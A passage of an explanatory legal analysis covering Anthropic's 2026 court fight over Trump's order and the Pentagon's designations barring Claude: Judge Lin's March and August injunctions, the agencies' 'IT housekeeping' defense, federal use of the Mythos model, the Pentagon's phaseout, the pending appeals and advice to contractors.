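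The hearing that Lin and Garcia described would not have been much of a burden. The government could have sent Anthropic a letter with the unclassified evidence and read its written reply. It could then have gone ahead anyway if it had a lawful reason, which is the main weakness of a due process victory. In the Hesai case, the court sent the matter back to the Pentagon and left the company on the list in the meantime. Anthropic got more from Lin because it had also shown that the measures were unlawful in substance.

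### Reaching the president through the agencies

Courts have been very reluctant to issue orders against a sitting president since 1867, when the Supreme Court refused to stop Andrew Johnson from enforcing Reconstruction laws in the South. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't authorize suits against the president either, because it covers agencies and the Supreme Court has held that the president is not one. A company in Anthropic's position therefore sues the officials who carry out the president's instructions. The steel companies did the same in 1952, when they sued Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer over President Truman's seizure of their mills.

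The government argued in the Northern District of California that Judge Lin could not declare the order unlawful, because a court cannot issue such a judgment against the president. Lin answered that Trump was not a party to the case and that Anthropic wanted only to stop the agencies from carrying out his order. Stopping the agencies was enough in practice, since Trump needed other officials to cancel contracts or block websites.

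A court can set aside an agency's decision, as Lin did with the supply chain designation, but not a president's post. For the order, she needed an injunction forbidding the agencies to act on it. At the July hearing, Mongan told Lin it could not be right that a company has no way to get a court to review a presidential order that uses no statutory power and violates the Constitution.

### The "IT housekeeping" defense

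Anthropic also had a claim against the agencies for their own decisions. Section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act bars an agency from imposing a sanction or issuing an order unless it acts within its delegated powers and "as authorized by law."

The agencies denied this. Their lawyers described the changes as "internal IT housekeeping, choosing amongst optional AI models." Harlow added at the hearing that several agencies had no contract with Anthropic and used Claude through a cloud company that offered many models. He thought courts should not review such everyday choices, Parloff reported.

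This would usually be a good defense, because an agency that tries two models and keeps the cheaper one has not punished anybody, and judges should not choose its software. But these agencies had not compared models. Lin pointed out that many had said they were cutting ties with Anthropic because of the president's order, mostly within hours of his post. She also found that the decisions had immediate legal effects, because Anthropic lost those agencies as customers and could no longer seek their business.

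The claim still required a final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The Pentagon and eight civilian agencies, including Treasury and GSA, had taken actions that met this test.

Five other agencies, including HHS and NASA, won on this claim. They had taken steps to comply, but Lin could not tell from the record whether they had made a final decision. She still held them liable for retaliation and for denying Anthropic a hearing, because neither claim required a final decision.

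The Section 558 ruling depends on those two constitutional claims. Lin found the nine agencies' actions unauthorized because they violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She had rejected the ultra vires claim, so the ruling does not rest on a finding that Trump lacked the power to give the order. The Section 558 claim could probably survive if the Ninth Circuit upheld either constitutional ruling. If the court reversed both, it would be much harder to reject the agencies' description of their actions as ordinary software choices.

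## Federal use of Claude after the court orders

No court has ordered a federal agency to use Claude. Judge Lin's two injunctions bar agencies from dropping it on Trump's order, but agencies can still drop it for their own lawful reasons. Civilian agencies have therefore been free to return to Anthropic since April. The Pentagon relied on a designation that Lin had no power to review, and had reportedly stopped using Anthropic's products by early October.

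### The March injunction

On March 26, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred the defendant agencies from "implementing, applying, or enforcing in any manner" Trump's order. She also barred them from enforcing anything they had already done in response to it and from keeping related guidance to staff or contractors in effect. A separate part of the injunction stopped the Pentagon from enforcing the Hegseth directive and the Section 3252 designation.

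Lin delayed the injunction for seven days so that the government could ask the Ninth Circuit to suspend it, and it took effect on April 2. The government had until April 6 to report how it was complying. Anthropic had to post a bond of only $100. Such a bond covers a defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be a mistake, so Lin evidently expected the injunction to cost the government very little.

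She ended by writing that the injunction "restores the status quo." Agencies could still do anything that had been lawful on February 27 before Trump's post. The Pentagon, for example, did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers if it followed the normal rules.

Lin also prohibited any action to "further the purposes" of Trump's order, so it is sometimes hard to tell which decisions the injunction allows. An agency can clearly leave Claude for a cheaper competitor, but it clearly can't cite the president's post as its reason. It is less clear whether an agency can demand permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes and end its contract when Anthropic refuses. This would probably be allowed if the agency made the same demand of every AI supplier, but a demand made only of Anthropic would look much more like a pretext for carrying out the order. Anthropic would still have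 to prove the motive, which is difficult when officials don't state it publicly.

Emil Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to work "productively with the government."

### The permanent injunction

Lin issued a separate order on relief with her August 27 ruling. According to the Clearinghouse's history of the Northern District of California case, she declared that the government's measures had violated the First Amendment, the Due Process Clause and the Administrative Procedure Act, and barred the government from giving effect to them. She also set aside the steps agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order. The final order still lets the Pentagon stop using Claude, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*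 (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out.

| | March 26 | August 27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How long it lasts | Until Lin decides the case | Permanently, unless a court changes it |
| Trump's order | Agencies may not carry it out | Agencies may not carry it out, and Lin sets aside what they had done |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | Suspended | Set aside |
| Section 3252 designation | Suspended | Set aside and sent back to the Pentagon |
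| Start | After seven days | At once |

Government lawyers argued that Anthropic did not need a permanent injunction and that Lin could set the measures aside or forbid them, but not both. In her August opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin answered that setting aside the designation would not affect Trump's order, which agencies could start following again. The government had also refused to make a binding commitment that they wouldn't. She denied its request for another seven-day delay because it had not shown that five months under the March injunction had caused any harm.

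The permanent injunction presumably does not bind the four defendants that took no part in the ban, such as the National Endowment for the Arts, because they won judgment on every claim.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are another exception. The government argued that a court cannot restrain the Federal Housing Finance Agency when it acts as conservator of the two mortgage companies, and Anthropic did not respond. Lin therefore limited the injunction to the agency. Its director could still keep both companies from using Claude, even though they had joined the ban because of Trump's post.

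Anthropic also did not sue some agencies, including the departments of Justice, Agriculture, Labor and Transportation. An official at one of those departments who rejected Claude because of Trump's order might not violate Lin's injunction, although Anthropic could file a new lawsuit and rely on her reasoning. The gap matters less because those departments can buy software through GSA, which the injunction covers.

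### Which civilian agencies could return

Lin required agencies to withdraw their instructions against using Claude, but not to restore access to it. Her August account of what each agency did ends in early March and doesn't record which agencies restored access.

The government's arguments that summer offer some indirect evidence about federal use. Its lawyers told Lin that Anthropic was not suffering the kind of harm that would justify an injunction, in part because it had not yet lost its federal contracts. Lin replied that Anthropic still had them because her March injunction had restored the earlier situation.

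GSA announced on February 27 that it was terminating the OneGov deal. If the lawyers were right, it must have reversed the termination or never completed it. But the lawyers may have meant only some contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the March designation.

GSA had also suspended Claude on its USAi platform and removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule. It did both in response to Trump's order, so from April 2 it could not keep either measure in place on that basis. Reversing them would have let agencies buy Claude again, but would not show that any agency did.

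For many agencies, the practical reasons to avoid Claude were probably stronger than the legal ones. The Treasury and the State Department, for example, had already moved to other companies' models. Returning to Claude would have meant changing software twice within a few months to use a supplier the president had publicly attacked, while the government was still appealing. An agency may lawfully decide that this is not worth the trouble. Anthropic could therefore keep losing customers because of the order after agencies had stopped enforcing it.

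Other agencies had less to reverse. HHS had kept its employees' Claude history, and Veterans Affairs and the National Nuclear Security Administration had only suspended or paused their use. All three could have resumed fairly easily, but that does not show that they did. Among the civilian agencies that had cut off Claude, the clearest sign of renewed use comes from NASA, and it involved a new model.

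### Mythos

On April 7, five days after the March injunction took effect, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program for using its new Mythos model in defensive cybersecurity. This work includes finding and fixing software weaknesses before attackers can use them.

Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing Mythos outside the company. According to a sworn statement that Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited in August, Anthropic later gave government partners access to the model. The company also committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to its national security customers.

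On April 17, seven weeks after Trump's order, Amodei talked with senior White House officials about "opportunities for collaboration" on Mythos. Anthropic described the talks in a sworn statement as "productive and constructive," and the government submitted nothing to contradict that description.

Lin also cited news reports from around that time that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, was setting up protocols to let agencies begin using Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had reportedly begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services in early March, less than two months before it reportedly began deploying Mythos.

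OMB, which is part of the White House, was reportedly helping agencies adopt another Anthropic product. The March injunction stopped agencies from enforcing the order but did not require the White House to provide this help. By the end of April, the White House was also reportedly drafting an executive action to help agencies use the company's newest models. White House staff were apparently preparing for the government to do business with Anthropic, although Trump had written that it never would again.

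The NSA's reported use is even harder to reconcile with the government's position, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, and the Section 4713 designation was still in force in April. The NSA may have had an exception, or the Pentagon may not have treated free access as a purchase covered by the designation. Either would make the reported use lawful, but neither explains why the department would let one of its most sensitive agencies use the newest model from a company it suspected of sabotage.

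A defender of the government could answer that its need for Mythos outweighed its fears about Anthropic. If Mythos can find dangerous flaws in important software, refusing to use it might leave those flaws for an attacker to find. People can also check whether a bug that Mythos reports is real, whereas a commander may not have time to check Claude's advice during an operation.

This is a reasonable case for using Mythos under supervision, but checking the bugs it reports would not reveal the ones it left out. Searching the government's software for weaknesses would give a supplier that wanted to harm the government a very good opportunity to do so. Lin noted that the government had given no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. In August, the government was still discussing uses of Mythos in what she called "an array of sensitive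 contexts."

The Mythos talks are much less informative about the original contract dispute, because Anthropic's two usage restrictions have little to do with repairing software. An official could object to those restrictions and still welcome Mythos for cybersecurity. That position would be sensible, but very different from Trump's ban on all of Anthropic's technology at every agency.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

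The Pentagon's removal of Claude was a separate legal matter. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer allowed 180 days for removing Anthropic's products, and that period ended on September 1.

Lin's March injunction did not affect the Section 4713 designation, which stayed in force throughout. The Pentagon also did not need a designation to stop its own use of Claude.

In June, Michael said the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers. According to MeriTalk, he said OpenAI's products and Google's Gemini were going onto classified networks with minimal disruption. Michael was one of the officials behind the change, so he had an interest in making it sound easy.

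MeriTalk also reported that the department and its contractors had to remove all Anthropic software by September 29. It attributed this deadline to the president's directive, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Lin had barred the Pentagon from carrying out that directive. September 29 is 180 days after April 2, when her March injunction took effect. The Pentagon may have restarted the 180-day period on that date under Section 4713, although MeriTalk does not say so.

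The six-month phaseout in Trump's order would have ended on August 27, the day Lin issued her final ruling. By then, civilian agencies could not enforce the deadline, and the Pentagon was not ready to meet it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on September 11 that the department was still moving its classified work. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation two weeks later.

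The Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products by October 5, according to a BBC report summarized in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, an article on the South Korean news site iNews24 (정, 2026). The department had planned to finish by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of several systems, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to sort and analyze intelligence. The Pentagon had meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. The article does not say whether the NSA had also stopped using Mythos.

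The delay supports both sides to some extent. The Pentagon did replace a supplier that many people had described as essential, which fits Hegseth's claim in February that it had other vendors. But the switch took seven months, during which the military kept using a product its leaders had called an unacceptable risk.

Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the September ruling as a victory for both Trump and the Pentagon. It was a political victory for Trump, but it did not revive his order. If the Ninth Circuit struck down Lin's injunction, the decision would mainly affect civilian agencies, because the Pentagon has already stopped using Claude. If the full D.C. Circuit overturned the Section 4713 designation, the Pentagon could still decline to use Claude. It would mainly lose its legal basis for making contractors do the same.

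### The appeals in the Ninth Circuit

The government appealed the March injunction on April 2, the day it took effect, but did not ask for an emergency order suspending it. Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported that there was still talk of reviving the contract. The government may also have doubted that it could prove urgent harm from an injunction that let it stop using Claude.

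On April 22 the government asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the appeal (No. 26-2011) because the D.C. Circuit was already considering overlapping questions on a faster schedule. The Ninth Circuit agreed on April 27. It told the government to file a motion on what should happen next no later than 21 days after the D.C. Circuit case ended.

On April 24, Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026) reported that Lin would not halt the California case during the appeals. As a result, she issued her final ruling about four weeks before the D.C. Circuit issued its own.

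The government's motion in the Ninth Circuit was due on October 16 if the D.C. Circuit case ended with the September 25 decision. But on October 13 Anthropic had asked for a rehearing, and the government could reasonably say the case was not over while that request was pending.

The paused appeal may no longer matter much, because a permanent injunction normally replaces a preliminary one, and an appeal of the earlier injunction then usually becomes moot. To reverse Lin's final ruling, the government would have to appeal that ruling too. It generally has 60 days to appeal a judgment, which gave it until October 26.

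The Clearinghouse's history of the Northern District of California case, last revised on October 19, mentions no appeal of the August ruling and no stay by a higher court. The government then had another week to appeal, so the lack of a recorded appeal does not show that it accepted the ruling. If it missed the deadline, Lin's decision about the order would almost certainly stand, whatever the D.C. Circuit does about the Pentagon's designation.

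### What contractors are told to do

After the March injunction, many contractors could have resumed using Claude, but their lawyers told them not to hurry. Taft's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration’s Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors* recommended "measured caution" because the government still had seven days to seek emergency relief. The advice was sensible, since a company that resumed using Claude might have had to remove it again a week later.

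The September ruling gave military contractors a stronger reason to be careful. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The law does not require most companies to go that far. Their obligations depend on whom they work for and where they use Claude:

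| Where the contractor uses Claude | Restrictions |
| --- | --- |
| In the Pentagon's information systems | The Section 4713 designation lets the Pentagon exclude it |
| In its own offices while working for the Pentagon | Depends on the contract and on how the Pentagon applies the designation |
| In work for a civilian agency covered by Lin's injunction | The agency may not enforce Trump's order, but may set lawful contract terms |
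| In work for private customers | None from Hegseth's ban, which Lin set aside |

A contractor that works only for civilian agencies has little legal reason to drop Claude now. One that also works for the Pentagon has to keep the two kinds of work separate and be able to prove it. The government's assurance in March that contractors could write software with Claude Code concerned the Section 3252 designation, so a company cannot safely assume that it also applies under Section 4713.

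A small contractor may find it cheaper to use another AI model for everything than to keep Claude only for work outside its Pentagon contracts. It might well stop using Claude for its civilian and private customers too, although no court has upheld a ban covering that work.
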